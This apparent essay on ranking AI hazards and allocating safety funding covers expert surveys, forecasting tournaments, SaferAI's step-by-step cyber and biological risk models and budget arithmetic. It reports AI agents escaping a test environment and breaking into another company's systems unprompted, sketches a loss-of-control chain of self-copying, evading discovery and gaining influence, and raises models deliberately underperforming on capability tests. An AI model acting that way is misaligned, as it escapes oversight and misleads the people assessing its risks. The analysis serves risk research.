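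Saeri and colleagues saw part of this problem when they tested the survey on six experts. They raised the threshold from $10 billion because some AI-related risks already cost more than that each year. The change left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. They also note that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, the scale understates power centralisation, because experts cannot choose a level above 5.

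MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, argues that most established risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is plausible if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but less obvious if it is $100 billion in losses spread across the world economy. The paper describes its percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies, which makes it hard to apply a threshold designed for dam safety.

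### What the mitigation figures show

The study's second scenario comes closest to providing evidence on where spending would help. Mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics, nine for weapons and cyberattacks, and eight for misalignment.

These falls take competitive dynamics down to 7%, below environmental harm at 12% and inequality at 11%, neither of which was in the original top five. A funder who expects governments to act sensibly anyway should care more about the second list, since it shows the risk the experts think would remain.

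But the size of a fall does not measure tractability, which is how far additional effort can reduce a hazard. Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations for the larger falls. The experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, useful measures may already be under way, or a risk that starts at 21% may have more room to fall than one that starts at 10%. The study cannot separate these explanations. It also gives no cost for the mitigations, so readers cannot work out how much risk reduction a million dollars would buy. The team says it did not ask how tractable each risk is or which measures would work.

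### Rankings by concern

All 272 experts also chose up to three risks that most concerned them, this time from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, 12.5% of the experts would have chosen each one, so the top choice was picked only about twice as often as chance would predict.

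Experts ranked overreliance on AI eighth by concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have reacted to prominent risks outside their own field, or cared about harms that the severity scale does not capture. Both explanations seem likely. Someone can reasonably worry about millions of people becoming dependent on chatbots without expecting a million deaths. The severity ratings are more relevant than the concern rankings to a budget aimed at catastrophes.

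The time horizon can change a risk's rank even more. In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), respondents ranked adverse outcomes of AI 30th by expected severity over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. These ranks are compatible, since AI could be a modest danger until 2028 and a much larger one later. But a funder who used the two-year list would give AI very little, and might start research too late to help when the danger arrived.

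The Forum's ranking is no help in dividing money within AI safety, because it groups most AI hazards into a single entry. It also compares AI with wars, storms and economic crises, so AI could fall in the ranking just because something else became more alarming. Economic conflict between states rose eight places in a year to first in the two-year list, probably because of the trade disputes of 2025. Those disputes could have lowered AI's rank even if nothing about AI had changed.

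The Forum's survey and the Delphi study both predate the AI incidents of July 2026, when hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems during a test. The people who rated misalignment therefore could not take those incidents into account.

### Why forecasters gave much lower numbers

The Delphi panelists were specialists in AI risk and did not need a record of accurate predictions to take part. Superforecasters have such a record, mostly on questions about events up to two years away. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought specialists and superforecasters together from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another.

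The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. These bonuses give people a reason to think carefully now, but they also reward knowing the group's opinion, which may be wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

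Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Their own panel gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, at least 60 times as high. Much of the difference may come from the tournament's definition of catastrophe, which required at least 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity, and did not count financial losses. If large disasters follow a power law, raising the threshold from one million deaths to 800 million would divide their frequency by about 28 with an exponent of 0.5, or by 800 with an exponent of 1. Either reduction could account for a large part of the gap.

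The choice of average also matters. The Delphi study reports means, while the tournament's headline figures are medians. If nine people say 1% and one says 95%, the mean is 10.4% and the median is 1%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so a minority with very high estimates could have raised the mean considerably. The mean can still be useful, because the minority may know something the others don't, but a funder should find out whether 10% is a common opinion or the average of very different ones.

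The way people enter their answers can have an even larger effect. In a related survey of the public, asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered the typical estimate from 5% to 1 in 15 million. One employee of the institute thought tournament participants were probably less susceptible, but nobody had tested this on them. The Delphi format may also push small probabilities up, because an expert who thinks a catastrophe has a 1-in-10,000 chance would have to give it 0.01 points out of 100.

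Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with estimates on forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. They cite a question on the website Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Far more events would kill at least 1,000 people than at least one million, so the comparison only weakly supports the panel's figures.

The tournament also shows that the ranking of hazards can depend on whether forecasters are asked about catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and an AI catastrophe at about 2%, but they put the chance of extinction at 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear war. A funder using these forecasts would rank nuclear weapons first if the goal were to prevent hundreds of millions of deaths, and AI first if it were mostly to ensure human survival.

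The organisers also asked participants how they would allocate an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers, and both groups gave AI the largest share of each. But when superforecasters were asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world with no existing spending, they gave the most to nuclear risk. They may have thought that nuclear weapons needed more money in total but that AI was more neglected. Funders are right to separate total need from neglect, but these questions treated AI as a single risk, so the answers don't help them choose between AI hazards.

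### Whether accuracy identifies the right experts

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither of the two groups had materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if people were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for their existing beliefs on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term.

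Differences between the samples may have contributed to the split between experts and superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a major threat. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that some people see more danger in general, which makes the Delphi study's use of separate panels a bigger problem.

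By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had resolved, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Experts working in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these questions, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

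Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On four measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The clearest miss was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups overestimated how quickly climate technology would improve.

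This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figures for AI catastrophe, since they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk when they assumed that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070. It does not prove that the figures were too low, because someone can misjudge how quickly AI learns mathematics and still be right that it will not kill 800 million people. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, which launched a month after participants stopped updating them at the end of October 2022.

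Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: assume no change, or continue the current trend. The choice of questions helped the rules, because many were about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no catastrophe will score well until one occurs. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, so a funder should prefer a group's median to the opinion of one impressive adviser.

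The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their views of existential risk. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold consistently higher or lower views of that risk than the least accurate quarter. The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range views to trust, but for now it cannot settle the dispute over AI catastrophe that way. More questions will resolve in 2030.

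### Weighting experts by their answers to known questions

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. It is a standard method of expert elicitation in fields such as nuclear safety and volcanology. Neither the Delphi study nor the World Economic Forum's survey used it.

Analysts mix the questions they care about with test questions. The analysts know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, below the middle figure 50% of the time, and below the high figure 95% of the time.

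The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these targets by at least as much through bad luck:

calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* × *I*), where *I* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of test questions, *p*ᵢ are the four target shares, *s*ᵢ are the shares the expert achieved, and χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. A separate information score is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ones. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a minimum.

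Suppose three experts answer 20 test questions about AI-assisted cyberattacks. The information scores are invented, and the calibration scores follow from the counts:

| Expert | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | – | – |
| Ana | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.0009 | 2.0 |
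| Cleo | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.2 |

Ben gives the narrowest ranges, but nine of the 20 answers fall outside them when only two should. He is badly overconfident, so his weight is zero. Ana and Cleo are equally well calibrated, but Ana's ranges are more informative, so she gets five times Cleo's weight. If Ana puts the chance of a major attack at 2%, Ben at 20% and Cleo at 5%, the simple average is 9% and the weighted average is (5 × 2% + 1 × 5%)/6, or 2.5%.

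In most validation studies, these weights have outperformed equal ones, chiefly because they produce more informative ranges. In the fairest tests, researchers set the weights using some of the known questions and check them on the rest. The advantage is smaller in those tests, and equal weights can be better calibrated. Performance weighting is therefore useful for reducing the influence of people like Ben, but it does not guarantee a better answer.

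Its value for AI depends on whether the test questions resemble the real one. The tournament gives some reason to doubt that they do, because accuracy over three years did not predict any particular view about 2100. Analysts could write good test questions about narrower quantities, such as how many novices in an unpublished trial completed a laboratory procedure with an AI system's help. If an expert answers those well, their estimates for that one step towards a biological attack should get somewhat more weight. Far fewer suitable tests exist for estimates of the chance that AI will escape human control, and almost none exist for estimates of the chance that a small group will use it to take power permanently.

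## Estimating losses from step-by-step causal models

When an expert gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance, that figure combines several judgements, and readers can't tell which ones matter. To build a risk model that separates these judgements, an analyst chooses one scenario, splits it into the steps between the hazard and the harm, estimates each step from tests, records or expert judgement, and combines the estimates. The analyst can then compare the results for the scenario with and without AI to see how much AI adds to the expected loss.

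Touzet and colleagues argue that a risk model needs both scenarios and numerical estimates. Estimates alone give an incomplete picture of the risk, but people need them to decide between one risk and another.

### An invented attack on a power grid

Suppose attackers make 50 serious attempts a year to black out a large region. An attacker has to break into a power company's office network (probability 0.2), move to the systems that control the equipment (0.1), and cause a long blackout (0.05). Each probability assumes the attacker has completed the previous step.

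50 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05 blackouts a year

Suppose attacks cause 0.05 blackouts a year, or one every 20 years on average. If each blackout costs $20 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. Now suppose AI helps attackers find their way to the control systems, raising their probability of success at that step from 0.1 to 0.3. The blackout rate triples to 0.15 a year and the expected loss to $3 billion a year, so AI adds $2 billion a year.

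An event tree sets out the same calculation as a series of branches, starting from the attempt and splitting at each step into success and failure. It also keeps track of attacks that get only part of the way, which still cost money:

| Where the attack ends | Cost each | Attacks a year without AI | Attacks a year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the network | none | 40 | 40 |
| In the office network | $10 million | 9 | 7 |
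| In the control systems, without a long blackout | $200 million | 0.95 | 2.85 |
| Long blackout | $20 billion | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The expected loss, including partial attacks, is $1.28 billion a year without AI and $3.64 billion with it. Blackouts account for most of each total, although they are by far the rarest outcome.

A fault tree works backwards from the harm to its possible causes. It is useful when an attacker has several ways to complete a step. For example, a fraudulent email might get an attacker into the network with probability 0.12, and a software flaw might do so with probability 0.09. If the attacker can try both, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.88 × 0.91), or about 0.2.

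### How uncertainty builds up

Nobody would know these probabilities exactly. Suppose each of the three has a 90% range from one-third of the estimate to three times the estimate, so that the chance of a break-in is probably between 0.07 and 0.6. Suppose also that the errors are independent and lognormal, so that an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

The range for the product is wider than the range for any one step, but narrower than the 27-fold error either way that would result if all three estimates were three times too high or too low. Independent errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale their widths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so three equal widths give a total √3 times as wide:

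3^√3 ≈ 6.7 either way, or about 45-fold from end to end

The rate of blackouts without AI could therefore be anywhere from about one in 130 years to one in three years, and the expected loss from blackouts anywhere from $150 million to $6.7 billion a year. Multiplying the three middle estimates gives $1 billion, which understates the expected loss. The average over the range is nearly $2 billion, because an error upwards by a given factor adds more than an error downwards by the same factor takes away.

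Most real models are too complicated to solve with a formula, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the range for the estimated loss.

Simulation can also show where more research would help. If the range for the blackout step were tenfold either way instead of threefold, the top of the total range would be about 260 times the bottom. Learning the exact chance of a break-in would reduce that ratio only to about 160, but learning the exact chance of a blackout would reduce it to about 22. A funder with money for one study should fund the one on blackouts.

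The ratio of expected losses with and without AI is more reliable than either total. An error in the number of attempts, the break-in step or the blackout step changes both totals by the same factor, so AI still triples the expected loss from blackouts. But a funder who wants to know how many dollars of loss AI adds needs the difference between the totals, which is as uncertain as the totals themselves.

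### From a test score to a probability

The power-grid example treats AI's effect as known. Estimating that effect is the hardest part of a real model, because there are few records of what attackers achieve with a particular AI system.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a method developed by the research organisation SaferAI for estimating losses from step-by-step causal models. They first choose scenarios and split each one into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. They estimate these inputs for attackers without AI, using past incidents where they can. They then choose a measurable sign of AI ability, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Experts judge how each input would change if attackers had an AI system that could do tasks up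 to a given difficulty. A simulation then combines the estimates.

In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried linking test scores to probabilities for a single step, in which a criminal group tries to create malware for an attack on a large company. They told experts that such a group would succeed 25% of the time without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. They then showed the experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and asked for the group's chance of success if each task were the hardest that its AI could solve. The fastest human teams had needed between seven minutes and five and a half hours for these tasks.

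The experts put the chance at 30–35% for the models available in early 2025 and at 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. With everything else in the scenario unchanged, the first range would raise the expected loss by 20–40% and the second by 60–160%.

Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. The experts had about 15 minutes for each task and saw the tasks in order of difficulty, which some felt had nudged their estimates upwards. They worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI system that solved hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware development is messier than puzzles, so a system's success at puzzles indicates little about how well it could develop malware.

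More puzzles would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the puzzles measure. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real task, such as uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI. One good uplift study may therefore be worth more to a funder than several new benchmarks.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI then applied the full method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which presents nine models of attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Two of the models cover sabotage of infrastructure, one at small facilities and one at large ones. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 categories, such as gaining access and moving through a network.

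In seven of the nine models, expected losses were higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. Losses were even higher with a hypothetical AI system that could do every task in the two benchmarks the team used. AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers. The increases came from different inputs in different scenarios, but never mainly from the number of attempts per attacker.

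The models for large infrastructure matter most for catastrophic risk. Their estimates assumed that current AI could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits (ways to take advantage of software flaws), but that an AI system at the top of the benchmarks probably could. OpenAI's tests of Astra showed that the first assumption is out of date.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench also shows a limit of the method. Once an AI system can do every task in a benchmark, a risk model that depends on the score will produce the same estimate for that system and for a much more dangerous successor.

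The bigger reservation is that human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small companies. The team approached 43 experts and recruited nine. Each had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a discussion. For the other eight models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the parts of five cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible figures.

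In the ransomware model, where simulated and human experts can be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. If the simulated experts also underestimated quantities in the other models, the risk estimates would be furthest below the true values where AI mainly increases the number of attacks, as in phishing. That would distort the ranking of scenarios as well as the totals.

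In two of the models, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce expected losses. One reason given in the estimates is that unreliable AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Another is a quirk of the estimation. The team calculates the average of a quantity from its lowest, most likely and highest values:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6

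Suppose the original estimate of a ransom payment has a lowest value of $1 million, a most likely value of $2 million and a highest value of $27 million. The average is $6 million if the most likely value counts four times as much as each of the others. A simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely payment to $3 million, but narrows the range to between $1 million and $8 million. The average then falls to $3.5 million, even though the expert expects AI to help the attacker. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way.

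They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but think the results can help with comparisons, such as setting priorities. That is reasonable within the ransomware model, where there are human estimates to check against. Comparisons between scenarios are harder to defend, because eight of the nine scenarios depend on simulated experts with known biases.

The team's checks on the method are useful but limited. In one check, described in the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that a good reviewer notices bad numbers, though the check involved only one reviewer and one model. A better test is whether the predictions come true. One of the models implies that ransomware attacks that both lock and steal data will increase once AI can do every task in BountyBench,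 the second benchmark, and the increase is large enough that security companies should be able to see it. If it does not happen, the model is wrong. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase risk is too vague to be tested this way.

### The same arithmetic for a biological attack

Murray and colleagues expect their method to work for biological weapons too, but fewer people know both AI and biology than know both AI and cybersecurity. They cite work by Luca Righetti at GovAI that estimates how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone attacker would become if AI made an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza.

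Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people with this training try to start an epidemic each year, 1% of them could make the virus, and someone who made it would have a 10% chance of starting an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is the product of these numbers, 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 deaths a year. If AI raises the share who could make the virus from 1% to 11%, the expected toll rises to 110,000.

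If 30% could already make the virus and AI raised this to 40%, expected deaths would rise from 300,000 to 400,000. AI adds 100,000 expected deaths in both cases, but it multiplies the risk by 11 in the first and by about 1.3 in the second. A funder who ranked hazards by this multiplier would treat the two cases very differently, although the same safeguard would save the same number of lives in each.

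Records can rule out some inputs. A 30% share implies 0.3 epidemics a year, and at that rate the chance of none in 20 years is about 0.25%. If 20 years had passed without such an epidemic, the analyst would have to lower the assumed number of attackers, their ability, or their success rate at the last step. The lack of biological attacks in recent years therefore limits estimates of the risk without AI, but it provides little evidence about the risk with AI.

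Uplift studies can measure how many people could complete parts of the laboratory work, but the loss estimate depends just as much on how many people want to start an epidemic, which these studies can't measure.

### Scenarios left out of the model

A model's total includes only the scenarios its builders thought to include. In the power-grid example, suppose attackers could also cause a blackout by corrupting a software update, which bypasses all three steps. If this happened once in 20 years on average, the true rate would be twice the calculated one, and studying the three steps more closely would not reveal the error.

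Analysts can account for routes missing from a causal model by adding a leak term, an extra probability that the harm happens by one of those routes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a model would normally include one, but they set theirs to zero for simplicity, so their results leave out the risk from routes they did not consider. Nobody has a good way to estimate the chance of something they have not thought of, but even a rough figure would remind readers that the total is incomplete.

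The choice of scenarios also favours kinds of attack seen in the past. The team's example gives 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, and the team kept those that were historically common, realistic, and likely to be affected by AI. It dropped amateur attacks on critical infrastructure, for instance, because amateurs generally can't carry them out, though one fear about AI is that it will make such attacks possible. The team recognises that if there are no attacks without AI, the analyst has no baseline to multiply and must estimate the new number from scratch.

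Murray and colleagues defend this choice by saying that novel scenarios probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Their example of a novel scenario was an AI agent acting as the attacker. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Murray and colleagues may still be right about losses over that year, because the intrusion did far less damage than ordinary cybercrime. But funders who care about catastrophes are planning for longer than a year, and novel scenarios may matter most to them.

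Wisakanto and colleagues try to reduce omissions by searching more systematically. Their framework lists an AI system's abilities, the dangerous subjects it knows about, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could harm. Assessors take each item in turn and imagine it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, holding everything else constant. They also ask whether harm could come from the system doing something well, doing it badly, or a mixture of the two, such as competently carrying out a dangerous plan because it has misunderstood the consequences.

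The price of this breadth is a shallower analysis of each scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues accept the exchange, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. As the SaferAI team summarises it, their suggested formula has only three parts:

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If an assessor can place each of the three parts only within a tenfold range, their product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. That is too wide to set a budget, but it may be enough to show that a neglected scenario deserves a detailed model. A funder could use the broad search to choose scenarios and a method like SaferAI's to study the most serious ones.

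A model can also contain steps that an attacker does not need. If an analyst adds two such steps to the power-grid example, each with a 50% chance of success, the calculated loss falls to a quarter of the true loss. To avoid this, the SaferAI team includes a step only if failing at it would stop the attack.

Even an estimate for a single scenario can miss very large losses. Suppose 99% of successful attacks cost $1 million and 1% cost $1 billion. The average is about $11 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will say $1 million. The SaferAI team asks experts how uncertain they are about the average, but acknowledges that this probably understates the total when a few enormous losses dominate. It recommends modelling those losses separately. Its cyber models also count only economic damage, which leaves out deaths from failed hospitals or water supplies. Without these additions,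 the models are better suited to everyday cybercrime than to catastrophes.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to leave out how one step's probability depends on another's. This dependence can matter more than the effect of AI itself.

In the power-grid example without AI, a fifth of the 50 attempts might come from skilled groups whose chances at the three steps are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15. If the other attackers' chances were 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, the average chances across all attackers would still be 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. But the skilled groups would cause 10 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.15, or 0.27 blackouts a year, and the others only 0.005. The expected loss would be about $5.5 billion a year instead of $1 billion.

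The simple calculation went wrong because attackers who have broken in are more likely to be skilled than attackers in general. Skilled groups carry out six of the ten successful break-ins each year, so the average chance of the next step is 0.2, not 0.1.

Murray and colleagues address this problem by asking experts for the chance of each step among attackers who have completed the previous one. If these estimates are correct, multiplying them gives the right answer. They are hard to make, because an expert has to imagine which attackers would remain after several steps. Each run of the simulation also takes all its inputs from one expert. If one expert gives 0.1 for each of three steps and another gives 0.3, the average product is 0.014. Picking an expert at random for each step would lower the average to 0.008 and hide the possibility that one of them is right about every step.

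SaferAI's models use Bayesian networks, which can represent these connections. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each cause to the things it influences, and a probability for each outcome given every combination of its causes. An analyst could add "attacker skill" with arrows to all three steps, and a successful break-in would then raise the estimate for the next step. The SaferAI models leave out most of these connections, partly because each one requires more estimates from experts who are already giving dozens. For example, the models don't fully capture how easier attacks would attract more attackers. If the threefold rise in success in the power-grid example also increased attempts from 50 to 75, the expected loss would be $4.5 billion instead of $3 billion.

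All the models start from test results, so they could all underestimate losses if the tests understate an AI system's ability. This could happen because the testers did not get the best out of the system or because it deliberately underperformed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tests understate its ability so badly that the true loss is ten times the calculated one. The expected loss is then 0.8 + (0.2 × 10), or 2.8 times the original figure. Murray and colleagues think this possibility would outweigh every other input if they included it. That would be a good argument for spending on better tests, because they would improve the estimates for all hazards.

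### Attackers and defenders who react

In the SaferAI cyber models, attackers use AI but defences stay as they were. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. This may hold for a year or two, but better defences could change the estimate substantially. If power companies responded to AI by halving the chance of a break-in, the expected loss with AI would fall from $3 billion to $1.5 billion.

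The models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI system's dangerous abilities. The team considers this realistic for now, because determined attackers can bypass most safeguards, and suggests adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. This factor may be the most useful part of the model for a funder. If safeguards stopped half the attackers in the power-grid example from using AI, the average chance of reaching the control systems would be 0.2, and the expected loss would fall from $3 billion to $2 billion, making the safeguards worth $1 billion a year.

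That figure assumes the attackers who lose access carry on as they did before AI. Some would find another AI system or choose an easier target. If half of them found an equally good substitute, the safeguards would be worth only $500 million. A model that ignores these responses therefore tends to overstate the benefit of blocking one route, especially when attackers have many others.

Criminals change their methods even without AI. The ransomware group Cl0p was once known for both locking and stealing its victims' data, but now it often only steals the data. Murray and colleagues expect to keep updating their models and to replace some of them. This upkeep costs money, but a funder who pays for a model once and uses it for five years will end up guarding against attacks that criminals have abandoned.

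### Loss of control

Comparing expected losses with and without AI does not work for loss of control, because the risk without AI is zero. The two estimates therefore share no errors that would cancel out, and there are no historical rates to start from.

Murray and colleagues believe their method can also work for loss of control, though it applies somewhat differently. They reason that loss of control, like a cyberattack, involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. This is plausible for a sudden loss of control but much less so for a gradual one, because no single event marks the change. The team does not claim that the method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, which seem to include gradual loss of control and much of the risk of extreme concentration of power.

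For the sudden form, a model could at least show where the uncertainty lies. Suppose AI agents have already escaped from a test environment, as they did in July 2026. A catastrophe might then require them to copy themselves to outside computers, avoid discovery for several weeks, and gain enough influence to cause mass harm. Researchers can test copying in a controlled setting and partly test evasion, but nobody can test the last step. If researchers narrowed the first two probabilities to threefold either way, but the third remained uncertain by a hundredfold either way, the three multiplied together would have a range of about 17,000-fold. The third probability alone has a range of 10,000-fold, so almost all the uncertainty would come from the last step.

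The tests would still be worth running, because a result close to zero at any essential step would lower the total even if the other steps were very uncertain. For example, if researchers found that agents almost never managed to copy themselves, the risk from this route would be small. But the finding would apply only to the AI systems tested, and only if those systems had been trying to copy themselves.

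Touzet and colleagues studied how five other industries, including nuclear power and aviation, deal with their most severe hazards. All five combine probability estimates with deterministic guarantees, requirements that a system must meet in specified conditions whatever the estimated odds. AI developers can't yet give such guarantees for systems whose inner workings come from training, so Touzet and colleagues recommend research on AI whose safety people can verify. A risk model cannot reliably value that research, because its benefit depends on the same untested steps as the risk.

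## Turning a ranking into a budget

Giving the most money to the largest hazards can waste money, because some hazards are much harder to reduce than others. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, recommends roughly this approach. It advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then allocating effort in proportion to expected harm.

### Equal returns on the last dollar

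Suppose a funder has $60 million to divide among three hazards. Hazard A has an expected loss of 100, B of 40 and C of 15, in any unit the funder cares about, such as thousands of deaths. Spending has diminishing returns. After the funder spends *x* million dollars on a hazard, the fraction of its expected loss that remains is

e^(−*x*/*k*)

The constant *k* reflects how expensive the hazard is to reduce. It is 200 for A, 20 for B and 10 for C. Halving a hazard costs about 0.69 × *k*, which comes to $139 million for A, $14 million for B and $7 million for C. Here are four ways to divide the money:

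| Split | A ($m) | B ($m) | C ($m) | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the largest hazard | 60 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| In proportion to expected loss | 38.7 | 15.5 | 5.8 | 46 |
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 48 |
| Best split | 18.5 | 29.6 | 11.9 | 50 |

Funding only the largest hazard avoids about half as much loss as the best split. The proportional split does much better, but in this example it does slightly worse than equal shares, which ignore the risk estimates.

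To find the best split, the funder has to compare the hazards by marginal risk reduction, the expected loss avoided by the next unit of money. For a hazard with expected loss *L*, the next million dollars avoids about (*L*/*k*) × e^(−*x*/*k*). Before any spending, that is 0.5 for A, 2 for B and 1.5 for C, so the first money should go to B. After about $6 million, B's return has fallen to 1.5, and C starts to receive money too. Hazard A gets nothing until B and C have received nearly $39 million between them and their returns have both fallen to 0.5. All three then share the rest of the $60 million, after which another million would avoid about 0.46 units of loss whichever hazard it went to.

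At the best split, an extra dollar would reduce risk by the same amount at every funded hazard. If the next million would avoid 0.6 units of risk at B and 0.4 at A, moving a million from A to B would avoid about 0.2 more units, and the funder should keep moving money until no such gain is left. A hazard should get nothing if its first dollar would reduce risk by less than the last dollar spent elsewhere. A smaller funder with $30 million should therefore spend nothing on hazard A, even though A is by far the largest hazard.

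The rule works when each million dollars achieves less than the one before, which isn't true of some projects. A half-built secure facility for testing dangerous models may reduce no risk, and the last few million dollars may produce the whole benefit. A funder considering such a project should compare the finished project with whatever else the same money would buy.

### What happens when tractability is uncertain

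The best split in the example depends on *k*, which represents tractability. If only the value of *k* for hazard A changes, the best split changes like this:

| *k* for A | A ($m) | B ($m) | C ($m) | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.3 | 15.7 | 5.0 | 82 |
| 100 | 32.4 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 61 |
| 200 | 18.5 | 29.6 | 11.9 | 50 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 41.6 | 17.9 | 48 |

Hazard A is equally large in every row, but its share of the budget ranges from about two-thirds to almost nothing. A funder who believes that *k* is 50 when it is 400 will avoid 37 units of loss instead of 48.

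An error in the size of the hazard matters about as much. Halving A's expected loss would cut its allocation from $18.5 million to $0.4 million, almost the same effect as doubling *k*. Funders therefore need to know tractability about as accurately as risk, but they usually know much less about it. The Delphi panel did not estimate it, and neither risk registers nor capability thresholds measure it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, but funders also need to know how much risk the monitoring removes, and nobody has published that.

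In the row where *k* is 50, the best split is close to the proportional one. Dividing money in proportion to expected loss is exactly right if *k* is proportional to expected loss, so that a hazard twice as large costs twice as much to halve. This might hold for flood defences in two similar towns, where the larger town needs a longer wall. There is no particular reason to expect it for AI hazards, because a large hazard may have a cheap partial remedy, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, while a smaller one may have no known remedy.

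### Measures that reduce several hazards

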